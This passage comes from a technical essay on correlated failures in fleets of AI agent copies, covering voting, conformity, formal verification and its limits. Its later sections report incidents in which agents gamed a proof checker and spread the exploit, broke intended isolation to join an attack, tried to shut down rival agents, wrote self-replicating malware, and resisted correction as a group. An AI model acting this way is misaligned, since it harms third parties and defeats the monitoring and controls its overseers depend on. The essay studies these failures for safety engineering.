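Now suppose the copies fail for a shared reason, such as a malformed reply from a service they all use. In any given hour this trigger occurs with a chance of 2 in a million, and it makes half of the 30,000 copies fail. Each copy still fails with a chance of one in a million per hour, so records from a single copy look the same as before. The fleet behaves very differently:

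| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per hour | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance of any failure in an hour | 3% | 0.0002% |
| Expected failures in ten years | About 2,600 | About 2,600 |
| How failures arrive | Almost always one at a time | 15,000 at once |
| Chance of 15,000 failures in one hour within ten years | Practically zero | 16% |

Which case is worse depends on the damage. The shared trigger is far safer if one failure would be a catastrophe, because most decades pass without any failure, but it is more dangerous if people can repair single failures and not thousands at once. An operator who sees only the expected number, 0.03, can't tell the two cases apart.

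Testing many copies at once doesn't help find a trigger that reaches all of them together. If 10,000 copies run in the same hour, either all of them are exposed to it or none are, so for this purpose they count as one test. By the rule of three, it would take 1.5 million clean hours, about 171 years, to show that the trigger's rate is below 2 in a million per hour. Testers therefore have to create possible triggers on purpose, for example by making a shared service return corrupt data.

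A shared trigger can make copies fail together even if they don't communicate. Behaviour can also spread between copies through shared files, so failures can cluster even when only one copy encounters the original cause.

### What happens to votes and backups

Operators often run several copies on the same task and take the majority answer. With three copies and the failure rates above:

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
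|---|---|---|
| One given copy is wrong | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| At least two of three are wrong | 3 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| All three are wrong | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 4 million |

Under the shared trigger, voting does not reduce failures. When the trigger occurs, each copy has an even chance of failing, so the majority is wrong half the time, even with 301 copies. Backups still help a little, because the copies are less likely to all fail. With ten copies, all of them fail about once in 500 million hours. But backups only help if something other than the copies, such as a test suite, can recognise the right answer.

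Adding voters can make errors more likely. If the trigger makes each copy fail with probability 0.6, a majority vote among three copies is wrong in 65 percent of triggered cases, and a vote among 101 copies is wrong in 98 percent. If the probability is 0.4, the figures are 35 percent and 2 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

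Passing votes through team leaders doesn't remove this limit. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers with a possible shared failure. The workers either all report to one supervisor or work in three teams that each pass on a majority verdict. If workers normally err 10 percent of the time, independently, the single supervisor's majority is wrong in 0.09 percent of cases and the three-team majority in 0.23 percent. If a shared failure then raises each worker's error rate to 60 percent in 1 percent of cases, the totals become about 0.8 and 0.9 percent. Most of these errors come from the shared failure, so the way the votes are organised makes much less difference proportionally.

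The correlation ρ between two copies' errors is a common measure of their dependence. If N copies each err with probability p, the variance of the share that err is p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that this variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero as N grows. *Odds Law* derives an effective committee size from the same formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the trigger example ρ is about 0.5, so by this measure 30,000 copies are equivalent to about two independent ones.

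But ρ can't fully describe the risk. Take two groups of three copies in which each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time and any given pair is wrong together 4 percent of the time:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 9% |
| All three wrong | 4% | 1% |
| Majority wrong | 4% | 10% |

Groups A and B have the same pairwise correlation, but A is better for voting and B is better for backups that need only one correct copy. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlation can't determine how often all members fail, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the same point about the error rate of large majority votes. An operator has to measure these joint failures directly.

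Correlated errors can also change the best voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of dependence to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. When wrongly approving something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful, the number of approvals that minimises the expected loss can differ from the number that would be best for independent voters. If a fleet requires three approvals out of five based on a calculation that assumed independence, that threshold may not be optimal.

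### How often language models fail together

Knight and Leveson tested the idea of voting among independently written programs in a 1986 experiment. Twenty-seven people wrote programs for the same specification of a missile launch system, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen and then ran on a million test inputs.

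At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and the programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs where programs in different languages both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

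Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from voting, which cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of that 387 came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can easily outvote. Of all possible groups of three, 68 percent had no failures. The rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, almost the whole shared block, because voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

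That experiment used one program from each combination of model, tool and language, so it didn't test copies. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, took repeated samples from each of twelve models on 224 programming problems. They measured how much of the improvement expected under independence a majority vote actually delivered:

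| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Among groups of five programs, same-model groups were still correct slightly more often overall than mixed groups, at 94 percent against 91 percent. This is probably because strong models contributed more of the same-model groups, so the programs in them were better to begin with. Using several models is therefore not always an improvement if it means replacing a strong model with weaker ones.

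Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. The gap between same-model and mixed pairs was also wider on edge cases. This is discouraging for rare failures, because operators would most like copies to differ on unusual inputs. Changing the prompt's style had almost no effect on whether programs failed together, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution, so giving copies different prompts may not make their errors differ.

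Models also share errors when they vote on factual questions. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, their vote would have been right 91 percent of the time, but it was right only 82.9 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions.

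Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the correlation between every pair, but even this predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3 percent. The observed rate is based on 17 problems, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but the whole interval is above the prediction.

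Findings differ on whether better models fail more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, whereas in Nogueira and colleagues' study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results can be true because the first concerns which wrong answer a model chooses and the second concerns which tests a program fails. Both studies find more overlap between models with a common origin, and identical copies share their entire origin.

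Similar wording is weaker evidence than shared failure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. For a typical request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same request look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The critique also found that prompting can make the answers more varied. These findings don't contradict the coding result, because programs can look different and still contain the same error.

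Copies may also be poor at reviewing each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, among sources with equal error rates, a model adopts more wrong answers from those whose errors resemble its own. If one copy judges a wrong answer plausible enough to give, another copy is likely to approve it.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a repository branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent was told to create something impressive, and over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk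 to one another.

The most serious example concerned a queue with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One such program would send 1,800 requests a minute, enough to exceed the earlier quota of 1,000 by itself. In one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. It makes some sense for an agent to send requests more often when few others do the same.

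Eighteen of the 30 copies could have chosen the same branch name without influencing one another, since that is the expected result if each chose it independently with probability 0.6. The copies' behavior is correlated because the same trigger reaches all of them and each responds with nearly the same probabilities. A little randomness in each copy's output doesn't remove this correlation. If one copy fails 60 percent of the time in a given situation, about 60 percent of the fleet will still fail when that situation occurs.

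Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude. Most of these examples are individual observations without a measured rate. They show that strong conformity can occur, but an operator can't use them to set ρ for another fleet.

### Copies that follow the majority

Agents that see one another's choices can become correlated without any shared trigger. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, Science Advances, 2026) examines how large a group can grow before its agents stop agreeing. The agents choose between two meaningless options. At each step, one agent sees the current choices of all the others and chooses again. It has no memory, and its prompt contains no instruction to agree with anyone.

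Their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives a formula for the agents' behaviour. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. An agent then chooses the first with probability

½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 3.5, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side about 80 percent of the time. A group of N agents quickly reaches full agreement if β is above half the natural logarithm of N (about 3.5 for 1,000 agents). Below that value, full agreement requires a rare fluctuation, and the average wait grows exponentially with N.

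For most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement breaks down at some size:

| Model | Group size at which quick agreement ends |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, since agents respond less to the same proportion when the list is longer. It sets the limit at β = 1, where agents begin to favour one side, and cites a size of about 50 for Llama 3 70B. The sizes therefore depend on how agreement is defined.

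All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't describe current agents. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, which suggests that the limits on group size have risen since. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo said the results "show a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. That ingredient already matters for failure estimates because, if one of two options turns out to be harmful, a few early choices can lead the whole fleet to take it.

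*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet in pairs and see only their partner's choice. Each agent tries to pick the same word as its partner and remembers its last five meetings. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, single agents had no preference, but groups favored one of the words, settling on it in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

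The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama 3.1 and another pair of words, single agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. A test of one agent, or of five, would have pointed to the wrong outcome for all of these larger groups. These are preferences between words, not harmful actions, but they show that both the rate and the direction of a behaviour can differ between one copy and many.

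### Formal methods with probabilities

Formal methods can do more than the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, because they can follow how copies interact over time. But they rely on different assumptions about independence:

| Method | What it can establish | Where independence enters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | How likely a property is, for fleets of any size | Copies make separate random choices, given the state of the fleet |
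| Fault-tolerance proofs | A property holds if at most a certain share of copies is faulty | Not in the proof, but often in the estimate of how many copies will be faulty |
| Mean-field limits | How the typical share of copies in each state changes in a large fleet | Random differences between copies average out |

Alessio Lomuscio and Edoardo Pirovano developed probabilistic model checking for swarms of any size. They replace some of the template's nondeterministic choices with known probabilities. For the small colony that needs guarding, a nondeterministic model shows only that all copies can die in the first round because nobody guards. If each of n copies independently guards with probability ½, the probability of this is 2⁻ⁿ, which is a quarter for two copies and less than one in a million for 20. The property "the colony survives the first round with a probability of at least 99.9999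 percent" therefore has an emergence threshold of 20.

Covering every n requires an abstraction here too, which can turn exact probabilities into ranges. If a model records only that two or more copies are ready to guard, the chance that none of them guards is between zero and a quarter. A checker can still prove a bound by using the worst value in the range. If this bound is too weak, the engineer can record larger numbers of copies exactly.

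The method can also represent a shared trigger if the engineer includes it in the environment. Suppose that in 1 percent of first rounds, all copies receive a false message that another copy is guarding, and they all rest. The chance that the colony dies is then at least 1 percent however large the colony is, so the threshold of 20 no longer holds and no higher threshold can replace it. If the engineer left the message out, the tool would calculate the model's probability correctly, but that probability would be a poor estimate for the real fleet.

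Fault-tolerance proofs avoid probabilities by assuming a limit on the number of faulty copies. Commonly, at most t of n copies are faulty, n is greater than 3t, and the faulty copies may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. A correct copy might accept a claim only after t + 1 copies have reported it, because at least one of them must be correct. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* checks such algorithms for every n with another form of counter abstraction. This abstraction records only which interval a count lies in, and the intervals depend on the parameters, such as "from 1 to t" or "at least t + 1". When one more copy enters a state, the count in the abstract model can either stay in its interval or move to the next.

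Such a proof covers every choice of which copies fail and what they do, so it doesn't assume that copies fail independently. With 30,000 copies, n > 3t allows up to 9,999 faulty ones. If copies fail independently at a rate of 10 percent, about 3,000 will fail, and a number near 10,000 is practically impossible. The shared trigger makes 15,000 fail, so the guarantee doesn't hold when the trigger occurs. In Anthropic's branch-name example, 18 out of 30 made the popular choice, which would also have exceeded the one-third limit if that choice had been a fault.

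Mean-field methods replace the individual copies with the share of the fleet in each state. Flint and colleagues first asked each language model for its probabilities in all 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. This turned the language model into a probabilistic template that they could simulate cheaply. For a very large population, the share xₖ of agents in memory state k then follows the equation

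dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance of such a meeting if any agent can meet any other at random. Flint and colleagues assume this, and they also assume that all agents run on the same model. A fleet in which each copy talks only to its own team would need a different equation.

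In a finite fleet, the shares fluctuate around the mean-field prediction, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√N. De Marzo and colleagues' approximation shows this for groups close to agreement, where the variance of m is about (2/N)e^(−2β). In a simpler case, suppose each of 30,000 copies independently chooses one of two files with equal probability. The number that choose the first file has a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 87. If the choices have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 1,500, or 5 percent of the fleet. It stays near 5 percent however many copies the operator adds.

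Similarity between copies can greatly change how often they exceed a shared request quota. Suppose 600 copies share a quota of 1,000 requests a minute, and each sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 requests a minute with equal probability. The mean-field prediction is 900 requests a minute, which is within the quota. If the copies choose independently, they exceed the quota about one minute in 8,000. If they all make the same choice, they send 0, 600, 1,200 or 1,800 requests and exceed it about half the time, although the average is still 900.

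Mean-field predictions are also least informative about rare events. They describe the typical share of copies in a state, and a failure that affects three copies out of 30,000 barely changes that share. Given enough time, a finite fleet can make a jump that the equation excludes, such as from agreement on one word to agreement on the other. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, the average wait for such large fluctuations grows exponentially with N, but only if nothing pushes all the copies in the same direction at once.

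## Where a running fleet departs from the verified model

A proof that covers every fleet size applies to a running fleet only if the model allows everything the copies and their environment do. If the model leaves out some of this behavior, the fleet can fail even though the proof is correct. Including behavior that never occurs only causes false alarms.

How much of the running fleet the verified model must describe correctly depends on the proof. The merge-lock proof allows the language model to make any choice, so it assumes little about the agents but a good deal about the lock. A proof that includes the agents' neural network assumes more about the copies, and an estimate of their failure rate assumes even more.

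### Copies that are not identical

Copies that start from the same set-up can soon differ. An update may reach some sessions hours before others, one team may give its agents an extra tool, and each session builds up its own memory. A template that leaves choices open already allows for different prompts, memories and language models, but an extra tool or credential can add an action that isn't in the template. The invariant was proved by checking the template's actions one at a time, so the proof doesn't cover the new action.

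Updates can cause failures even when engineers have verified both versions. Suppose version 1 of an agent takes locks in alphabetical order, so "lock10" comes before "lock2", and version 2 takes them in numerical order. A fleet that runs only one of the versions can't deadlock, whatever its size. But during the update, a copy of version 1 can take lock10 while a copy of version 2 takes lock2, and each then waits forever for the lock the other holds.

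In the deadlock proof, the copy holding whichever held lock comes last in the order can only be waiting for a later lock, which must be free. That step fails here because, in version 1's order, lock2 is the last lock held, but its holder is waiting for lock10, which comes earlier.

Symmetry reduction also fails in a mixed fleet, because copies 1 and 2 might both be running version 1, and checking them would then miss violations that involve other versions. The engineer can treat each version as its own template, as with the writers and reviewers, but with ten versions in service at once, a property of two copies would take 55 checks, one for each pair of versions, including pairs of the same version.

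Even a small difference in instructions can change what copies do to each other. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut down their rivals, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. So the template must include an action such as stopping another copy's process if the permissions allow it, even if the engineer can't imagine why a copy would do it.

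### Copies that learn from one another

A template's list of allowed actions stays the same throughout a run, but agents that read shared files can pick up new ways of acting. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. Software checked their proofs, and accepted proofs went into a shared library where other agents could read them. One agent found a weakness in the checker, and the exploit spread through the group in about 27 minutes.

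The agents had solved 37 problems correctly before the discovery. An observer who treated those 37 honest proofs as independent tests would have put the cheating rate below about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After the discovery, the agents effectively used the exploit on all 34 remaining problems.

Agents running the same model also responded differently from one another. About 9 percent exploited the weakness, and another 5 percent joined in after first following the rules. About 24 percent raised the alarm, and 62 percent never noticed it. Competition may partly explain this, because an accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else.

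The agents' instructions told them not to cheat. A template built from these instructions would have left the exploit out of its list of actions, and the records would have supported that omission until the exploit was discovered. Any proof based on the template would then have failed because its most basic claim, that it covered every possible action, was false.

An engineer can model this kind of learning by adding one fact to the environment, "the library contains an exploit", and one to each copy, "has read it". Reading an entry doesn't use it up, so if one copy can apply the exploit, any number of others can too. That result would have been a useful warning, but the model only covers a kind of content the engineer thought of in advance. If the template needs a new fact for everything a copy might learn from a file, the number of local states has no limit, and backward search may never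 end.

Copies may also start in different states. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a fresh agent began a problem with only the notes of an earlier agent. The usual template has a single starting state, and an invariant proof first shows that the invariant is true in that state. If the notes survive a restart, the new fleet begins in a different state, and a fault that an operator tried to clear by restarting every copy may return immediately.

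*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) finds in a randomised test that one agent's admission of cheating can increase cheating by others, while one honest agent can reduce it. Messages from peers had no effect on agents that had already decided, so prevention has to come before an agent's first attempt.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* includes networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, in which honest agents either stay silent or post warnings. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread by getting agents to rewrite a file that describes their character. Agents with no task and an empty file were the most susceptible. Coding tasks gave some protection, mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the idea on.

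A paragraph warning against self-spreading ideas made agents in that study completely immune, and some of them persuaded infected agents to restore their files. But the warning described the exact threat in the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence that a warning would stop a bad habit nobody has foreseen, such as the exploit in the DeepMind study.

Cutting off communication would stop such spread, but according to Kumari, the DeepMind researchers argue against it because the same channels carried both the exploit and the warnings. They recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. In their study, the agents that raised the alarm couldn't remove a false proof or block another agent, and nobody was watching the feedback channel.

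### Channels missing from the model

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. The agents ran on several different models, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

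Isolation makes it very easy to prove a property for any number of copies. Suppose a server gives each copy one half of a password and accepts only one request per copy. Checking one copy confirms that it never holds both halves. If no copy's steps depend on another's, all the other copies can be deleted from any run without affecting the one that remains. The property therefore has a cutoff of 1, meaning that the check of one copy proves it for any number.

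If two copies can exchange messages, one can ask for the first half of the password and receive the second half from the other. The property then fails whenever there are two or more copies, but a check of one copy still passes. The proof fails at the step that removes the other copies, because the receiving copy cannot complete the password without the sender.

The number of copies, n, can be wrong for the same reason. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate evaluation runs. A verification model of one run leaves out the copies in the others, so the real fleet contained more copies than any single run.

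The proof of the merge lock already covers copies that conspire, so it doesn't rely on isolation. But a hidden channel can undermine any argument that infers the safety of the group from the safety of each copy. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. He also describes a hacking group that split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. In such a case, a check on each agent's task can pass because the harm comes from the tasks combined.

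It is uncertain how much worse the messages made the OpenAI agents. Anderson points out that an agent probably would not have found the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been easier to persuade than a typical copy. This makes little difference to a safety proof, which has to cover the most susceptible copies too.

A more cautious model would let any two copies that share a service communicate through it, until someone proves that the service prevents this. The checker would then reject the password property, and the engineer would have to examine the services before claiming isolation.

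Even intended communication can be hard to model. Anthropic notes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A template with a fixed list of messages suits the first arrangement much better than the second.

### Outputs that depend on load

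Most templates assume that a copy's behaviour depends only on its own state and what it receives from the environment. But how busy a server is can also change what a language model writes. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its programs split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests arrive with it. Occasionally the difference changes which word scores highest,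 and everything after that word can then change too.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one). It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". With programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

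In a fleet, the other requests may come from other copies, so the number of copies, n, can affect each copy's output even though n does not appear in the template. This matters for a proof only if the template contains the neural network.

In Kouvaros and colleagues' proof about agents that guard a colony, the extra copies in a larger fleet imitate existing ones. This requires that adding a copy not change the outputs of the other copies' networks. If all the networks run on one server, however, an extra copy changes the batch size, which can change the rounding in the networks' calculations. A copy that scores guarding and resting almost equally may then switch from one to the other. The engineer can repair the proof by allowing both actions in the model whenever their scores differ by less than the largest possible rounding error.

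The alternative is to make the server's results independent of the batch. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55. Thinking Machines reduced that to 42 by improving one component. The company hadn't put much effort into speed, so the slowdown may shrink. Batch independence also makes the copies more alike, because at temperature 0 any two that receive the same input will make the same mistake.

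Load also affects how long operations take. Suppose the lock server frees the lock after 60 seconds because merges have always finished well within that time. If a merge takes two seconds per copy in the fleet, it takes 20 seconds with ten copies and 62 with 31. With 31 or more copies, the server frees the lock before the merge finishes, so a second copy can start merging. An interleaved model would reveal this error with only two copies, since it lets one copy be arbitrarily slow. An engineer who removes the error from the model by adding the assumption that "merges finish within a minute" has also assumed, without stating it, that the fleet has at most 30 copies.

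### Interrupted steps and finite resources

Proofs treat many operations as a single step that either happens completely or not at all. They also rarely mention memory. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what happens when such assumptions meet real machines. They tested and read the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

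| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol itself | 0 | |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server applies the same update twice because the network delivered it twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A required feature is missing from the specification |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs, though they looked specifically for them. Unverified systems of this kind, even mature ones, have many, so the proofs were effective. The bugs they did find were where the proofs relied on assumptions about unverified code. This connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in it.

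Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar don't cover liveness, so these failures don't contradict their theorems, though the distinction may not matter to users. Others violated safety. When Verdi made its regular snapshots of its data, it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed data.

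The merge lock could fail in a similar way. Suppose the lock server grants a copy the lock before recording the grant on disk. If the server crashes in between, it restarts with the lock free while the copy is merging. This violates the invariant "if the lock is free, nobody is merging". The proof shows that three actions preserve the invariant, but the model did not include a restart. If the server writes to disk first, a crash can leave the lock marked as taken when no copy holds it, which is safe but blocks every copy from merging.

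A message that arrives twice is just as dangerous. Copy 1 sends "release", copy 2 takes the lock, and then a duplicate of copy 1's message frees the lock while copy 2 is merging. The proof assumed that only a merging copy can release the lock. The server has to number each turn with the lock and check that a release includes the right number. Checking only that the release comes from the current holder isn't enough, because copy 1 may have taken the lock a second time before its old message arrives.

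Verdi's bugs with limited resources resemble failures that appear only above a certain fleet size. When a server falls behind, the leading server sends it all the requests it has missed:

| Requests missed | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| About 200 | The message didn't fit into the receiver's buffer, and the receiver crashed |
| About 2,500 | The message was too large to send, and the leader stopped answering clients |
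| More than 500,000 | The leader ran out of stack memory and crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues found the last bug only after applying fixes for the other two. It was in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. The proof about that program was correct, but it did not account for the limited memory a real computer has for processing a long list. Proofs for every n are especially prone to this problem because they cover fleets too large for any server to handle. An engineer can still keep the safety guarantee by making a server refuse new requests when it reaches its limit. The model then needs a step in which a request fails and nothing else changes.

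One of the specification bugs shows why people can trust a passing check too much. IronFleet's program prevented a repeated request from taking effect twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't regard the feature as part of the property they had promised, but even so, an application that relied on the feature would have failed without it.

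The study covered three prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for reliable percentages. A determined search found no bugs in the protocols, but this doesn't prove that there are none.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

An engineer can repair most of these faults by extending the model. Researchers disagree about whether a model can be extended enough to verify AI systems that act in the wider world, where nobody has an exact specification of the environment.

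Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that verification is worth attempting. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. The evidence may be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen.

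The main argument is that tests alone can't provide high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, so the measured failure rate no longer applies.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the bolder claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define exact limits on actions. People could then require even an AI system that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and they would only need to check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks).

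In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated method extracted the procedure that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. A verifier then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Addition has an unusually clear specification.

Critics answer that the proposal leaves the hardest work undone. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which Dickson considers very hard to obtain. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might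 become irrelevant when physical theory next changes.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental as well as practical. One result is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and model checkers routinely solve easy cases of problems from harder classes.

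Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact. It can be a set of models, or a single model that deliberately permits more than can actually happen. This answers part of Dickson's objection, because an engineer who doesn't know how fast a copy runs can allow every speed. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade even though physics was incomplete. Unlike a bridge, however, an agent can adapt to the checks on it, and one in the DeepMind study searched for what the checker had missed.

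Allowing too much in the model also helps only with uncertainty that somebody has noticed. An engineer using a model in which any two agents may communicate could not have certified the OpenAI agents as isolated, but one who checked a hundred models that all assumed isolation would have got the same wrong answer from each. If the engineer instead allows anything that might conceivably happen, the checker will find a violation of almost every useful property. The dispute is therefore largely about whether, for a given task, there is a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove something.

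A separate difficulty is that the specification the software enforces may differ from the intended one. In the DeepMind study, every accepted submission passed the automatic checks, so the system met the enforced specification. The intended specification was that each submission proves its problem. The checks did not fully enforce this, even though mathematics is one of the few fields where people can state such a requirement exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them.

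*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports "considerable disagreement" about whether building software with machine-checked proofs is practical at all. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI tools for proving theorems to make it routine. Cao and colleagues' 29 protocol proofs, most of them written by language models, support this expectation for software. They are not evidence about the world model or the specification, which people had already supplied.

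Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim far more than they deliver.

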